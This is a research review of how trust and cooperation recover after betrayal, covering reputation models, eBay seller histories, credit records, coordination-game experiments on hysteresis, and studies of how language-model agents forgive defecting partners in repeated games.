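Forgiving at random works well between two players, as in generous tit for tat, but Schmid found that it fails when others are watching. If each onlooker privately decides whether to overlook a refusal, they create new disagreements about the person who refused. Donors who sometimes helped people they considered bad did less harm, because everyone could see the help, but this improved cooperation only slightly at best.

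Graded scores are more promising. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues, 2023) models onlookers who add to or subtract from a person's score and consider the person good if the score reaches a threshold. Four of the leading eight did well with such scores, even with a lot of noise. Suppose scores run from 0 to 5 and the threshold is 3. Someone with a score of 5 is still considered good after two misread acts. But that person can also cheat twice and still be considered good, and someone whose score has fallen to 0 needs three good acts to recover.

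Lee and colleagues quantify the same trade-off in a model where both help and reputation vary continuously. A milder reaction to lost reputation settles disagreements sooner, but cooperation must be more valuable for it to deter cheating. In a simple case of the model, let *s* be the share of a small loss of reputation that comes back as a further loss after everyone has acted and judged once, so a milder reaction means a smaller *s*. If everyone sees everything, each round multiplies a small disagreement by *s*. The disagreement halves every round when *s* is 0.5, and takes about three rounds to halve when *s* is 0.8. Cooperation is stable only if the benefit of help is more than 1/*s* times its cost, which is 2 times the cost when *s* is 0.5 and 1.25 times when *s* is 0.8.

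Onlookers can also look twice and condemn someone only if both looks show a refusal. If each look is wrong 5% of the time and the errors are independent, they will mistake cooperation for refusal only 0.25% of the time, but they will miss nearly 10% of real refusals.

The most direct remedy is for everyone to share one judgement. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* notes that Ohtsuki and Iwasa in effect assumed a central authority that watches everyone and assigns reputations. Gossip can partly replace such an authority, and Hilbe and colleagues cite experiments in which it brought people's opinions into line even though they had all seen the same events. Online marketplaces go further and publish a single record for each seller.

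### What happened to eBay sellers after a first bad rating

A public record doesn't make recovery quick. Cabral and Hortacsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, followed the histories of sellers on eBay. Weekly sales grew by an average of 5% a week before a seller's first negative rating and shrank by 8% a week afterwards. If the decline lasted four weeks at that rate, sales would fall to 72% of their level before the rating, and to 59% of what they would have been if growth had continued. These rates describe the initial decline, so we can't tell from them when sales recover or how far.

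After a seller's first negative rating, further ones arrived 25% faster and hurt sales much less. One explanation is that buyers learn the most from the first negative rating because it ends a spotless record, while a second adds little to what they already suspect.

Sales may have declined partly because of the seller's behaviour, as well as buyers' distrust. A damaged reputation is worth less, so the seller has less reason to protect it with careful service, which would explain why more complaints followed. Buyers might instead complain more readily about a seller who already has a negative rating. To check this, Cabral and Hortacsu asked a student to compare the comments that came with first and second negative ratings, without revealing which was which. The student found the second one nastier in 51% of cases, about what chance would produce. The researchers therefore think sellers changed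 their behaviour. The test is indirect, though, since buyers could complain more often without complaining more harshly.

A seller might also have decided to leave before the first complaint. Sellers with worse reputations were more likely to leave eBay, and those about to leave received more negative ratings than their lifetime average. Someone who is winding down a business may both sell less and take less care. The decision to leave would then explain both the bad rating and the falling sales, and part of the decline would have happened without the rating.

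Prices are better evidence than sales of what buyers think, since offering fewer goods doesn't make buyers bid less for each one. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) cites two early studies in which negative comments lowered selling prices, at least for some products. So buyers probably did lose trust, but the fall in sales doesn't measure how much. Sellers' departures also complicate any estimate of recovery, because if those with the worst records leave, those who remain will seem to have recovered better than sellers in general.

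### Why newcomers pay for other people's offences

A seller can leave and come back under another name. Sellers will abandon a name that is worth less than a new one, so a bad record can't hurt them more than starting again would. If buyers readily trust newcomers, an offender can get the same trust by registering again.

Friedman and Resnick describe a woman who invented an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend to win sympathy in an online support group. When members found out and expelled her, she moved on to other groups with new stories. A similar hoax in a group for parents of premature babies led members to ask newcomers to prove they were parents, and the suspicion discouraged some newcomers.

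Their model shows how much distrust of newcomers is necessary. Players meet at random in a prisoner's dilemma. Each earns 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1. After each round, a share *a* of the players leaves and an equal number of newcomers arrives.

If nobody can change names, the group can treat newcomers well and punish an offender for just one round. If name changes are free, an offender could escape that punishment by coming back as a newcomer. Newcomers therefore have to cooperate with established players, even though those players sometimes cheat them.

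The necessary amount follows from comparing the two positions. Let *q* be the chance that an established player cheats a newcomer. Each time this happens, the newcomer loses 2 points compared with mutual cooperation, and the established player gains 1. A newcomer meets an established player with probability 1 − *a*, and an established player meets a newcomer with probability *a*. Being established is therefore worth *q* × (2(1 − *a*) + *a*), or *q* × (2 − *a*), more points in that round. An offender gains 1 point by cheating and is still there to pay for it in the next round with probability 1 − *a*. Cheating doesn't pay if

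*q* × (1 − *a*) × (2 − *a*) ≥ 1

The dues take more from the newcomer than they give the other player. In a large group with very few mistakes, this lowers the average payoff from 1 to 1 − *a*/(2 − *a*).

| Average stay | How often established players must cheat newcomers | Average payoff, relative to full cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 50 rounds | 52% | 99% |
| 10 rounds | 58% | 95% |
| 5 rounds | 69% | 89% |

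Friedman and Resnick prove that no other arrangement does much better when players sometimes make mistakes. Without mistakes, a group could welcome every newcomer and stop cooperating only if somebody cheated. In a large group, though, somebody will make a mistake in almost every round, and real newcomers look the same as offenders with new names.

An entry fee could replace the dues, but a fee that deters rich offenders may exclude poor newcomers. Suppose players stay for ten rounds on average, so that full cooperation is worth 10 points to each. If a fee of 100 feels like a loss of only 1 point to a rich player, the fee must be at least 111 to deter that player from cheating. A poor player, to whom a fee of 111 feels like a loss of 111 points, would not pay it to gain 10.

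Friedman and Resnick's preferred solution is a name that each person can obtain only once per community. A trusted intermediary checks who is applying and certifies the new name without seeing it, using a cryptographic technique called a blind signature. Members can then trust newcomers who hold such a name and distrust everyone else. Because offenders cannot escape their record by changing names, they can regain cooperation after one round of punishment, and honest newcomers don't have to be treated as possible past offenders.

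### How long should a record last?

A short record lets people recover from an offence, but it also limits how long others can punish them. As with punishment between two players, a larger gain from cheating requires a longer penalty. If a permanent record relies on victims to report offences, a victim whose report would end all future dealings with the offender has less to lose by cheating in return, and may do that instead of reporting.

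The level of detail in a record can matter as much as its length. In *Community Enforcement of Trust with Bounded Memory*, Bhaskar and Thomas (2019) study large societies in which people meet at random and records of past offences disappear after a fixed time. For example, if lenders can see defaults from the past five years, they should refuse to lend to a defaulter until the record is clean, to deter defaults.

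If lenders exclude borrowers for five years after a default, a borrower who defaulted more than four years ago is a good risk, because the record will soon be clean and another default would restart the five years. A lender can therefore profit by lending a year early, which cuts the exclusion to four years. Borrowers in their fourth year then become a good risk for the same reason, and so on, until nobody is excluded and defaulting goes unpunished. *The Design of Credit Information Systems*, an earlier version of Bhaskar and Thomas's paper that deals with credit, shows that this happens however long records last. The result covers equilibria that survive small random differences in what players gain.

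Hiding the date of a default keeps the penalty in place. Suppose lenders can see only whether a borrower has defaulted in the past five years. A new default would add four years of exclusion for a borrower with one year left, but only one year for a borrower with four years left. Recent defaulters therefore have little reason to repay a new loan, and lenders who can't tell the two apart refuse to lend to either. After five years, the mark disappears and lenders treat the borrower like anyone with a clean record. In this model, showing the date would remove the penalty and end lending, even though it might seem fairer to borrowers whose exclusion is almost over.

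Deterrence also suffers if people can delete bad entries from their own records, which is much like partly changing their name. *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (2024) models a prisoner's dilemma between anonymous players who can erase entries. If players expect to stay long enough, they almost always defect in every equilibrium. If they expect to stay for an intermediate time, some cooperation is possible when defecting gains a player more against a cooperator than against a defector, as it does with Axelrod's payoffs.

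## When does distrust outlast its cause?

Distrust can persist after a partner has reformed, even if nobody is still punishing the offence. Someone who avoids the partner may never find out about the change, or both sides may hold back because each expects the other to. Experiments on teamwork show that groups can get stuck holding back like this, and that a temporary incentive can get some of them to cooperate. There is much less direct evidence about trust after a betrayal.

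### What counts as hysteresis

A system shows hysteresis if its present state depends on past conditions, so that reversing a change in conditions doesn't reverse its effect. For example, as the cost of cooperating slowly rises, the share of people who cooperate may stay high until it suddenly collapses. When the cost falls again, cooperation returns only at a lower cost than the one where it collapsed, if at all. Without hysteresis, it would return at the same cost. On a graph of the share who cooperate against the cost, hysteresis makes the outward and return paths form a loop.

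In *The Effect of Hysteresis on Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, Romero (2011) gives an example in which a condition varies between 0.2 and 0.8. As the condition rises, the outcome stays high until 0.58 and then drops, but as the condition falls, the outcome stays low until 0.42. The outcome at 0.5 is therefore 0.94 if the condition has risen to that value and 0.058 if it has fallen to it.

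Slow recovery can produce a loop similar to the one hysteresis produces. If people need ten rounds to adjust and the cost changes every three, cooperation will lag behind the cost both as it rises and as it falls. An experimenter can tell the two apart by restoring the original cost and waiting. If recovery is only slow, cooperation will eventually return to its earlier level, but under hysteresis it will stay low for as long as the cost stays there.

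A lasting record of damage differs from both because the record is itself a condition that hasn't returned to its old value. If cooperation recovers once someone deletes the record, the record was keeping cooperation low.

### When avoidance cuts off the evidence

Distrust can outlast its cause when it leads people to stop cooperating. Someone who stops lending to a friend, for example, doesn't learn whether the friend would now repay them. People who keep observing a reformed partner usually regain trust eventually.

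Suppose Ann plays a trust game in which she can keep $6 or pass it to a partner who may return $9. She passes if she thinks the chance of getting $9 back is at least two-thirds. She starts at 80%, as if she had seen three good returns and no bad ones, and counts all evidence equally. The partner cheats twice. Her trust falls to 67% and then to 57%, so she stops passing.

If Ann could still see what the partner would have returned, two good decisions would bring her back to 67%, and she would pass again. If she can't see those decisions, she stays at 57% permanently, even if the partner would now return $9 every time.

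She may also give up on a partner who was reliable all along. If the partner returns $9 in 90% of rounds, at random, there is a 4% chance that bad luck will eventually make her stop, or 22% if the first round goes badly. If the partner returns $9 only half the time, she is certain to find out and stop. She therefore corrects her mistake only if she trusts too much.

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat burned by sitting on a hot stove lid won't sit on a cold one either. They show that learners who repeat what has worked become biased against options that at first look worse than they are. Such learners may seem afraid of risk or unwilling to change even if they are neither. Ann doesn't give bad news extra weight, and her arithmetic is correct. A more patient person would tolerate a few more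 failures, because each round also provides information, but could still abandon a good partner.

Forgetting can end the avoidance. If the two betrayals lose 10% of their weight each round while Ann's general trust in people stays the same, she will be willing to try again after seven rounds. Avoidance therefore makes distrust permanent only if she remembers the betrayals well enough, or if she wouldn't risk $6 on a stranger either.

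In 2010, psychologists Detlef Fetchenhauer and David Dunning tested how missing evidence affects trust. According to the Association for Psychological Science, participants watched short videos of other people and decided whether to trust each one in an economic game. PsyBlog's *The Trust Gap* reports 120 participants, each with €7.50 at stake. Participants generally underestimated how trustworthy the people in the videos were, even when accurate estimates earned them money. Those who learned how every person would have behaved became less cynical than those who learned this only about people they had trusted, or who learned nothing.

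This is good evidence that one-sided feedback fails to correct excessive distrust, but weaker evidence that it causes the distrust, because participants who received no feedback were also too cynical. Psychologie Aktuell's *If only we knew how trustworthy we are* mentions another possible cause, that people underestimate others to guard against serious mistakes. The experiment also measured trust in a series of strangers, whereas someone who has seen a particular partner cheat has better grounds for distrust and may need more evidence to overcome it.

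### When distrust proves itself right

Distrust can also last when both sides see everything, because people who expect little cooperation may offer little themselves. Let T be the percentage of rounds in which each side expects the other to cooperate. Let x be the percentage in which each would cooperate even without trust, for example because of a contract or supervision. Suppose that trust adds 40 percentage points of cooperation, but only if T is at least 50:

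- Cooperation = x + 40 if T is at least 50, and x otherwise.
- Next round's T = the average of this round's T and this round's cooperation.

If x is 30, two parties who expect 70% cooperation from each other get it, and so do two who expect 30%. Both states are stable. The distrustful pair are right about each other, whereas Ann is wrong about her reformed partner.

The high state survives as long as x + 40 is at least 50, so cooperation collapses if x stays below 10. The low state survives as long as x is below 50, so cooperation returns only if x rises to at least 50. This 40-point gap equals the amount of cooperation that depends on trust. If trust added nothing, the two thresholds would be the same and there would be no hysteresis.

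One extra round of disruption can prevent trust from recovering. Suppose x drops from 30 to 5 while trust is at 70%. Trust falls to 57.5%, then 51.3%, then 48.1%. If x returns to 30 after two rounds, trust recovers fully. If it returns after three, trust settles at 30%, which is 43% of its earlier level.

To escape distrust, the pair need a temporary push that raises trust to at least 50%. Trust will then keep rising to 70% on its own, even if x goes back to 30.

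| Value of x during the push | Rounds needed to escape from T = 30% |
|---|---|
| 40 | No length is enough |
| 55 | 3 |
| 60 | 2 |
| 80 | 1 |

Permanently raising support to 40 would achieve less than a single round at 80. Trust would rise only to 40%, and only while the support lasted.

Lount and colleagues found that after an early betrayal, some people nearly always cooperated and others hardly ever did. This split looks like two stable states, but mutual distrust cannot explain it, because the scripted partner then cooperated regardless of what participants did. Missing evidence can't explain it either, since participants saw every move.

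### Two unproved propositions

Pant and Yu make a similar argument about organisations. In their model, trust strengthens reciprocity, so when a partner does more than expected, an organisation gains more by cooperating in return if it trusts that partner more. They propose that the model may have several equilibria with different levels of long-run cooperation, and that initial trust determines which one the parties reach. They support this only with a short paragraph labelled "Intuition", where they argue that high trust encourages cooperation, which builds trust, while low trust does the reverse.

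The intuition is reasonable, but the equations don't guarantee it. At zero trust, reciprocity disappears and each side has only its other reasons to cooperate. If those reasons lead short-sighted players to cooperate more than expected, trust grows from zero and the low-trust state isn't stable. Both states can last only if players cooperate less than expected when trust is low and more than expected when trust is high. Pant and Yu don't show when this happens. They describe a way to compute equilibria but don't report an example with two.

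Their simulations can't fill the gap, because the simulated partner follows a set course of violation and then cooperation, regardless of trust. Accordingly, the strength of reciprocity had zero correlation with every outcome they report. It should matter a great deal if the two partners' responses to each other were keeping trust down.

Another of Pant and Yu's propositions, "Hysteresis and Irreversibility", holds that cooperation remains depressed after severe violations and that full recovery "may be infeasible within reasonable timeframes". They attribute this to reputation damage fading slowly, which explains why recovery would be delayed but not why the loss would be irreversible. Real hysteresis could occur if the damage kept trust low for long enough to push the parties into a stable low-trust state, where they would remain after the damage had faded. That would require multiple equilibria,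 which Pant and Yu haven't demonstrated.

### Raising the cost of cooperation and lowering it again

Romero tested hysteresis directly with 128 students in fixed groups of four. In each of 60 rounds, every student chose high or low effort, and high effort paid off only if all four chose it. The cost of effort changed gradually. At a cost of 0.5, a student who chose high effort earned $3 if the other three did too and lost $1.50 otherwise. A student who chose low effort earned $0.75 whatever the others did. High effort was therefore worth the risk only if the chance that all three others would choose it was at least 50%.

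For 16 groups, the cost rose from just below 0 to just above 1 and then fell. For the other 16, it started high, fell and then rose. Each group played three rounds at a cost of 0.5 before the cost changed direction and three after.

| Order of costs | Direction when the cost was 0.5 | Students choosing high effort | Groups in which all four did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, high, low | Rising | 88% | 85% |
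| Low, high, low | Falling | 71% | 56% |
| High, low, high | Falling | 35% | 13% |
| High, low, high | Rising | 72% | 69% |

Once all groups were playing the same game, those that had started with low costs succeeded in 85% of rounds, and those that had started with high costs succeeded in 13%. A temporary fall in the cost then raised the success rate of the groups that had started with high costs to 69%.

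The closest parallel to a damaged relationship is the case in which conditions worsened and then returned to what they had been. Success was 85% before conditions worsened, but it recovered to only 56% after they returned. This difference is less certain than the others (p = 0.045 on a one-sided test).

Earlier success also seems to have protected these groups. In Romero's simple model, no one keeps choosing high effort once its cost rises above 1, so groups whose cost later falls from that level should do equally badly whatever their history. But groups that had once cooperated succeeded in 56% of rounds, compared with 13% for those that hadn't. Many students had hardly stopped choosing high effort at all. At a cost of 0.99, 66% still chose it, although it could earn them only four cents more than low effort and could lose them $4.44.

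The experiment kept the cost at 0.5 for three rounds each time, so it can't fully separate hysteresis from slow adjustment. Some groups might have changed their behavior if the cost had stayed there longer.

### Can a temporary bonus free a group?

*Overcoming Coordination Failure in Firms and Organizations* (Brandts, 2009) describes an experiment that kept conditions constant for ten rounds at a time. Four students played the employees of a firm, and each chose how many hours to work hard, from 0 to 40 in steps of ten. Everyone's bonus depended on the employee who worked least.

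The bonus began at 6 experimental pesetas an hour (500 pesetas were worth a dollar or a euro). When all four employees were putting in zero hours, one who went up to ten lost 50 pesetas unless the other three did the same, in which case that employee gained 10. This was worth trying only if each colleague was at least about 94% likely to follow. As intended, most firms got stuck, and the lowest effort was zero in 71% of the observations from the first ten rounds.

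The experimenters then raised the bonus to 8, 10 or 14. At 14, an employee gained 90 pesetas from a successful step, so the step was worth taking if each colleague was at least about 71% likely to follow. (Brandts gives 76%, but his payoff table implies 71%.) Effort rose after every increase, and the largest bonus worked no better than the smaller ones.

The number of people who responded strongly mattered more. Among the 38 firms at zero before the increase, the lowest effort ten rounds later averaged 15.6 hours if one employee had immediately raised their effort by at least 20 hours, and 30 hours if all four had. This fits a threshold, although firms with several strong responders may also have started with more optimistic members.

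In ten firms, the bonus rose from 6 to 14 and then returned to 6. Two firms never got above zero. Of the other eight, two kept everyone at 40 hours after the cut, and six declined at first. Two of those six later regained their earlier level, and four settled at a lower one. The temporary increase therefore led to a lasting improvement in at least four of the ten firms.

Brandts and Cooper, in *A Change Would Do You Good*, write that cutting the incentives had "little effect on behavior" once people had coordinated. This describes the firms whose bonus fell only to 10, where average effort kept rising, better than those whose bonus returned to 6, where average effort fell sharply. They also conclude that history matters in only one direction, because raising effort is easier than lowering it. That seems too strong, since half of the eight improved firms settled at a lower level.

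Whether a firm recovered depended on how the other employees responded to the first slip. In the two firms that recovered, the other employees kept working hard, and those who had slipped returned to working hard too. In the four that didn't, at least one of the other employees cut back in the next round. The leniency that Fudenberg and colleagues found in repeated prisoner's dilemmas could protect trust in the same way, by keeping one lapse from setting off another.

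Groups that get stuck may also differ from those that don't. The economist Omar Al-Ubaydli randomly assigned groups to a good or bad start in a similar game. The start affected later play, but by less than you would expect from comparing groups that had reached good or bad outcomes on their own. Part of the reason is that cautious people are more likely to reach the bad outcome and to stay in it. Couples or companies that remain estranged may also have been more wary from the beginning, so the betrayal may not explain all of their continuing distrust.

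### From teamwork to trust

These experiments show that expectations can keep cooperation low after conditions improve, but none of the participants had betrayed each other. In the effort games, a person whose colleagues all work hard earns the most by working hard too. After a betrayal, the person who was betrayed must also worry that the partner would gain by cheating again.

A repeated prisoner's dilemma can have the same two stable states. Suppose two players start a new game with Axelrod's payoffs, and each chooses between tit for tat and always defecting. If they weight each round at 0.6 of the one before, tit for tat does better only if the other player is at least 50% likely to choose it too, the same chance Romero's students needed at a cost of 0.5. If the weight is 0.9, a 6% chance is enough, because tit for tat loses only 1 point compared with always defecting if the other player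 defects, and gains 16 if the other player also chooses tit for tat. Two players with a long future together therefore have reason to try cooperating even when each expects the other to defect. Distrust is harder to escape when the relationship may end soon or one more betrayal would do great harm.

Romero's model also suggests that hysteresis occurs only if people respond strongly enough to differences in payoff, and that people in pairs must respond about 27% more strongly than people in groups of four. The effects found in groups of four may therefore not be the same size in pairs.

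### Ways out

If avoidance keeps trust low, a small trial may be enough to restore it. At 57% confidence, Ann expects to lose 86 cents by passing $6, but less than 9 cents by passing 60 cents. Two good returns would raise her confidence back to her threshold. The trial is useful only if the partner's conduct with small sums predicts his conduct with large ones, and a partner who plans to cheat may repay 60 cents so that Ann will pass him $6.

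Other people can give Ann the missing evidence without any risk to her, as long as someone still deals with the partner. If everyone avoids him, nobody has anything recent to report, and the first person to try again gives all the others useful information.

Mutual distrust is harder to end this way. Accurate reports of how the two sides have recently treated each other will only confirm their low expectations. A small trial may also fail. In the two-line model, a gesture can raise trust from 30% to 45%, but trust falls back once the gesture ends. A larger push, even a temporary one, such as a guarantee against losses or a bonus for joint results, can work as long as both sides see it and each expects the other to respond.

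Starting small can still help if it makes the first step less risky for both sides. Romero cites an experiment by Weber in which groups that started with a few members and gradually grew to 12 could sustain high effort, while groups that started with 12 never did. Partners could begin with a limited project and expand it while cooperation is high.

Communication can also coordinate the change. In a later experiment that Brandts describes, 77 of 86 firms had at least one employee choosing zero effort after ten rounds. Participants playing managers then took over, and effort generally rose more when they could send messages to their employees, and more still when employees could reply. But a manager in that game has little reason to ask for effort he doesn't want, whereas a partner who plans to cheat again has a strong reason to promise cooperation. Schweitzer and colleagues found that a promise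 restored much less trust after lies than after cheating alone. After a deception, a guarantee that pays the injured party if the partner cheats would probably be more convincing than another promise.

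## Do AI agents restore trust in a partner that failed?

AI agents often cooperate again with a partner that failed them, but some models do so within a round or two and others hardly ever do. Whether a given model forgives can depend on what it reads about the partner and how much of the past it remembers. Most experiments record only an agent's next move after a defection. The most detailed study of what happens over many good rounds found that some models regained part of their trust, but it had few runs and its tables don't support all of its conclusions.

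Most of these agents are large language models. Before each move, the agent receives a text prompt containing the rules and whatever record of earlier rounds the experimenter includes, then outputs its choice. That record is the agent's only information about its partner.

### Does a model forgive one defection?

In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), Akata, Schulz and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4 play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with a program that defected in round 1 and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 never cooperated again after the defection, but it cooperated in all ten rounds with a program that always cooperated. Relabelling the options, changing the cover story and lengthening the game made little difference.

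Distrust is only one possible explanation for GPT-4's continued defection. GPT-4 was told when the game would end, and it earned 10 points a round by defecting on a cooperative partner, compared with 8 for cooperating. It defected in every round even when the researchers told it in advance that the partner would defect once and otherwise cooperate. Nine rounds of cooperation from the partner had not led GPT-4 to cooperate again, but it did so when the researchers told it that the partner sometimes makes mistakes.

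Another OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, retaliated once and then cooperated for the remaining eight rounds. Its return to cooperation is poor evidence of trust, because it defected in nine of ten rounds against the program that always cooperated.

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, measured how often each model cooperated in the round immediately after its partner exploited it. They ran tournaments with Axelrod's payoffs, in which each match had a 10% chance of ending after every round.

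| Model | Against mostly fixed strategies | Same, with a random player added in every phase | Against mostly language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | – | – | 62.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 15.5% | 23.4% | 47.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.4% | 11.0% | 9.1% |

GPT-4o mini forgave three times as often among other language models as among fixed strategies such as tit for tat, so a model's forgiveness rate depends partly on its opponents, though the researchers ran each tournament only once. A model can also cooperate often but rarely forgive. In the tournament where GPT-4o mini forgave 15.5% of the time, it cooperated in 88% of its moves. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) reports that Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 cooperate more than people do overall, but we can't infer from that how they respond to a betrayal.

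If two copies of a model have been cooperating and one defects, these rates imply that mutual cooperation would return after about 3 rounds on average for Claude 3 Haiku, 12 for GPT-4o mini and 49 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Matches lasted only about nine rounds on average, so a match between two copies of Gemini would usually end before they cooperated again. These estimates assume that each copy's next move depends only on the last round, and that it cooperates as often after each kind of round as it did in the tournament of mostly language models. This is crude, since the models could see up to 20 earlier moves and some of their opponents moved at random.

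A conciliatory move can bring cooperation back faster. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) describes a test in which an agent and another player choose quantities, and their combined earnings are highest when each chooses 3.75. In round 6, the experimenters made the other player choose 5.625, and the agent responded with 5. In round 7, they made the other player choose only 2.5, and the agent went back to 3.75. The paper describes this as trust falling to zero and then returning. However, it infers the level of trust from the agent's choices, so the trust figures add no information beyond those choices.

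### Apologies from newer models

*From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Mistral Large 3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro between August and October 2026. The researchers told two copies of the same model what had supposedly happened in a first round that neither had played. Each copy decided whether to apologise, saw the other's decision and message, and then chose its next move.

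The table covers cases in which one copy had defected on a cooperative partner and then apologised.

| Model | Defector cooperated next | Injured partner cooperated next |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini almost always cooperated after apologising, but their partners often did not trust the apologies enough to risk cooperating. After a round in which both sides had defected, both copies of each model cooperated almost every time. The lower rates in the table therefore suggest that these models are less willing to cooperate after a one-sided defection, even when the partner that defected has apologised.

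Claude sometimes defected without apologising, and the injured partner then cooperated only 46% of the time. The lack of an apology may not have caused the lower cooperation rate. Claude chose when to apologise, and its partner was a copy of the same model reading much the same description, so whatever led one copy to apologise could also have led the other to cooperate.

In a second experiment, an agent that apologised could also take over some of its partner's penalty points. When GPT-5.5 or Gemini did this after a one-sided defection, both sides then cooperated. Mutual cooperation did not follow in the same way when Claude or Mistral took over points. Taking over points was not a real sacrifice, because the experiment ended after the next move and the transferred points did not count.

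The injured partner made only one choice in each trial, before seeing any good behaviour from the other partner. These results therefore show how willing the newer models are to give a partner another chance, but not whether trust would recover if that partner then behaved well.

### Paying to check a partner's work

Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, followed agents for longer and measured trust by how often they paid to check a teammate's work. In the game, four agents must enter a four-part password to escape from a room. Each agent knows one part, the answer to a simple arithmetic puzzle. Three agents are copies of the model under test, and the fourth, D, is a program that gives right or wrong answers on a fixed schedule.

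In each round, an agent can pass, pay one of its four coins to see and solve another agent's puzzle, or volunteer a password. A correct password frees everyone still alive, while a wrong one kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers, the game eliminates one agent at random. Agents that escape score their remaining coins, and the others get nothing. Checking another agent's puzzle therefore lowers the score an agent can escape with, but an agent that skips the check risks dying.

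Some models check more than others regardless of their partners, so Chen compared each model with a version of itself that remembered nothing from earlier games and therefore treated D as a stranger each time. In the other conditions, the agents carried a running summary from game to game. The table shows the total checks per game by all three copies.

| Model | No memory | D never fails | D fails only in game 1 | Share of the reduction kept |
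|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 | 100% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 | 68% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 | None |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 | None |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 | – |

With a flawless partner, the first four models cut their checking by 58% to 85%. The last column shows how much of that reduction remained after D failed once. For example, Opus made 3.53 fewer checks with a flawless partner than with no memory, and 2.75 fewer after an early failure, so it kept 78% of the reduction. Gemini 2.5 Flash barely changed its checking with a flawless partner, so it had no clear reduction to keep.

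Chen writes that after the early failure, checking settled well above the level for a flawless partner. This is true of Opus, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Sonnet checked 2.19 times a game after a failure and 2.20 times without one. By this measure, a single early failure did no lasting harm to Sonnet's trust in its partner.

But this comparison may hide a small effect. The figure for the flawless partner includes game 1, when agents have no record of the partner and probably check the most. The figure after a failure excludes game 1, because Chen counts only games in which D was right. If the flawless series also had 11 games, and Sonnet made 5.30 checks in the first, it averaged 1.89 in the other ten. The fairer comparison would then be 2.19 checks after a failure with 1.89 for the flawless partner.

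The samples are too small to show whether a difference of that size is real. Chen ran each model through only five series with a flawless partner and ten with each schedule of failures. The paper also describes GPT-5.4 mini's reduction in checking as statistically significant in one place and not significant in another.

Chen concludes that trust recovers more slowly than it forms. Charts of checking in each game partly support this, but the paper reports no recovery times and no test of the difference. The averages in the table mix the first good game after the failure with the tenth, so they can't show how much trust had returned by the end.

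D's failures were also wrong sums, with no sign of bad intent. People forgive failures of competence more readily than dishonesty, so these results may not carry over to a partner that cheats.

### Distrust of the partner or of the whole team?

The total number of checks is an imperfect measure of trust in D because it includes the copies' checks of one another. Chen also reports the share of checks aimed at D. Multiplying the total by this share gives the approximate number of checks of D per game.

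| Model | No memory | D never fails | D fails only in game 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.18 | 0.16 | 0.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.25 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.76 |

For GPT-5.1, the two measures lead to opposite conclusions. Its total checking after the failure was well below the level with no memory, which suggests that it kept most of its trust. But the total was low because GPT-5.1 checked its own copies less. It checked D, the partner that failed, almost three times as often as it checked a stranger in D's place. Gemini 3.1 Pro checked D nearly ten times as often as it checked a stranger.

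These multiples exaggerate the loss of trust. Without memory, both models start by checking the first two puzzles and rarely reach D's, the fourth. Their low starting figures therefore reflect their checking order as well as how much they trust a stranger. The comparison with a flawless partner is more reliable, and it also shows that both models had become much warier of D.

Most of the reduction in checks with a flawless partner also came from fewer checks of teammates other than D. GPT-5.1 made 2.38 fewer checks a game than it did with no memory, but only about 0.14 of these were checks of D. Opus made 3.53 fewer, of which about 1.02 were checks of D. The agents may have come to trust their teammates in general, or they may have found a routine that worked. One Opus agent wrote that everyone now escaped "in a single round". A game that ends after one round leaves little time to check anybody,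 and agents normally check D in rounds 2 and 3.

A model can do very badly if it distrusts its whole team after one member fails, or if it never stops checking. Gemini 2.5 Flash made more than five checks a game in almost every condition, and 99% of its deaths happened because nobody volunteered. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 3.79 coins a game with a flawless partner and 1.92 when D failed in the first two games. D's wrong answers directly caused part of that drop, so lost trust doesn't explain all of it.

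### Failures close together and far apart

Chen concludes that suspicion lasts far longer after two failures in a row than after two failures spread apart. The paper gives full figures for the two Claude models, again counting only games in which D was right.

| Games in which D failed | Opus: checks per game | Opus: share aimed at D | Sonnet: checks per game | Sonnet: share aimed at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
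| None | 1.33 | 12.3% | 2.20 | 24.0% |
| 1 | 2.11 | 24.6% | 2.19 | 24.7% |
| 1 and 2 | 2.23 | 52.7% | 2.13 | 57.3% |
| 1 and 5 | 2.27 | 36.8% | 2.11 | 23.7% |
| 4 and 5 | 2.51 | 27.4% | 2.87 | 38.8% |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 2.59 | 59.4% | 2.15 | 44.8% |

When D failed in games 1 and 2, both Claude models made almost exactly as many checks in total as when it failed in games 1 and 5, but they directed far more of them at D. Each model checked D about 1.2 times per game, the same as with no memory. On average over the next nine games, D therefore received none of the extra trust that a good record would have earned.

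When the two failures came together in games 4 and 5, both models checked more than they did after spread failures, though Opus only slightly. Sonnet also aimed a larger share of its checks at D, while Opus aimed a smaller share (27.4%, compared with 36.8% after spread failures). Chen nevertheless says that both clustered schedules kept this share well above the spread schedule's.

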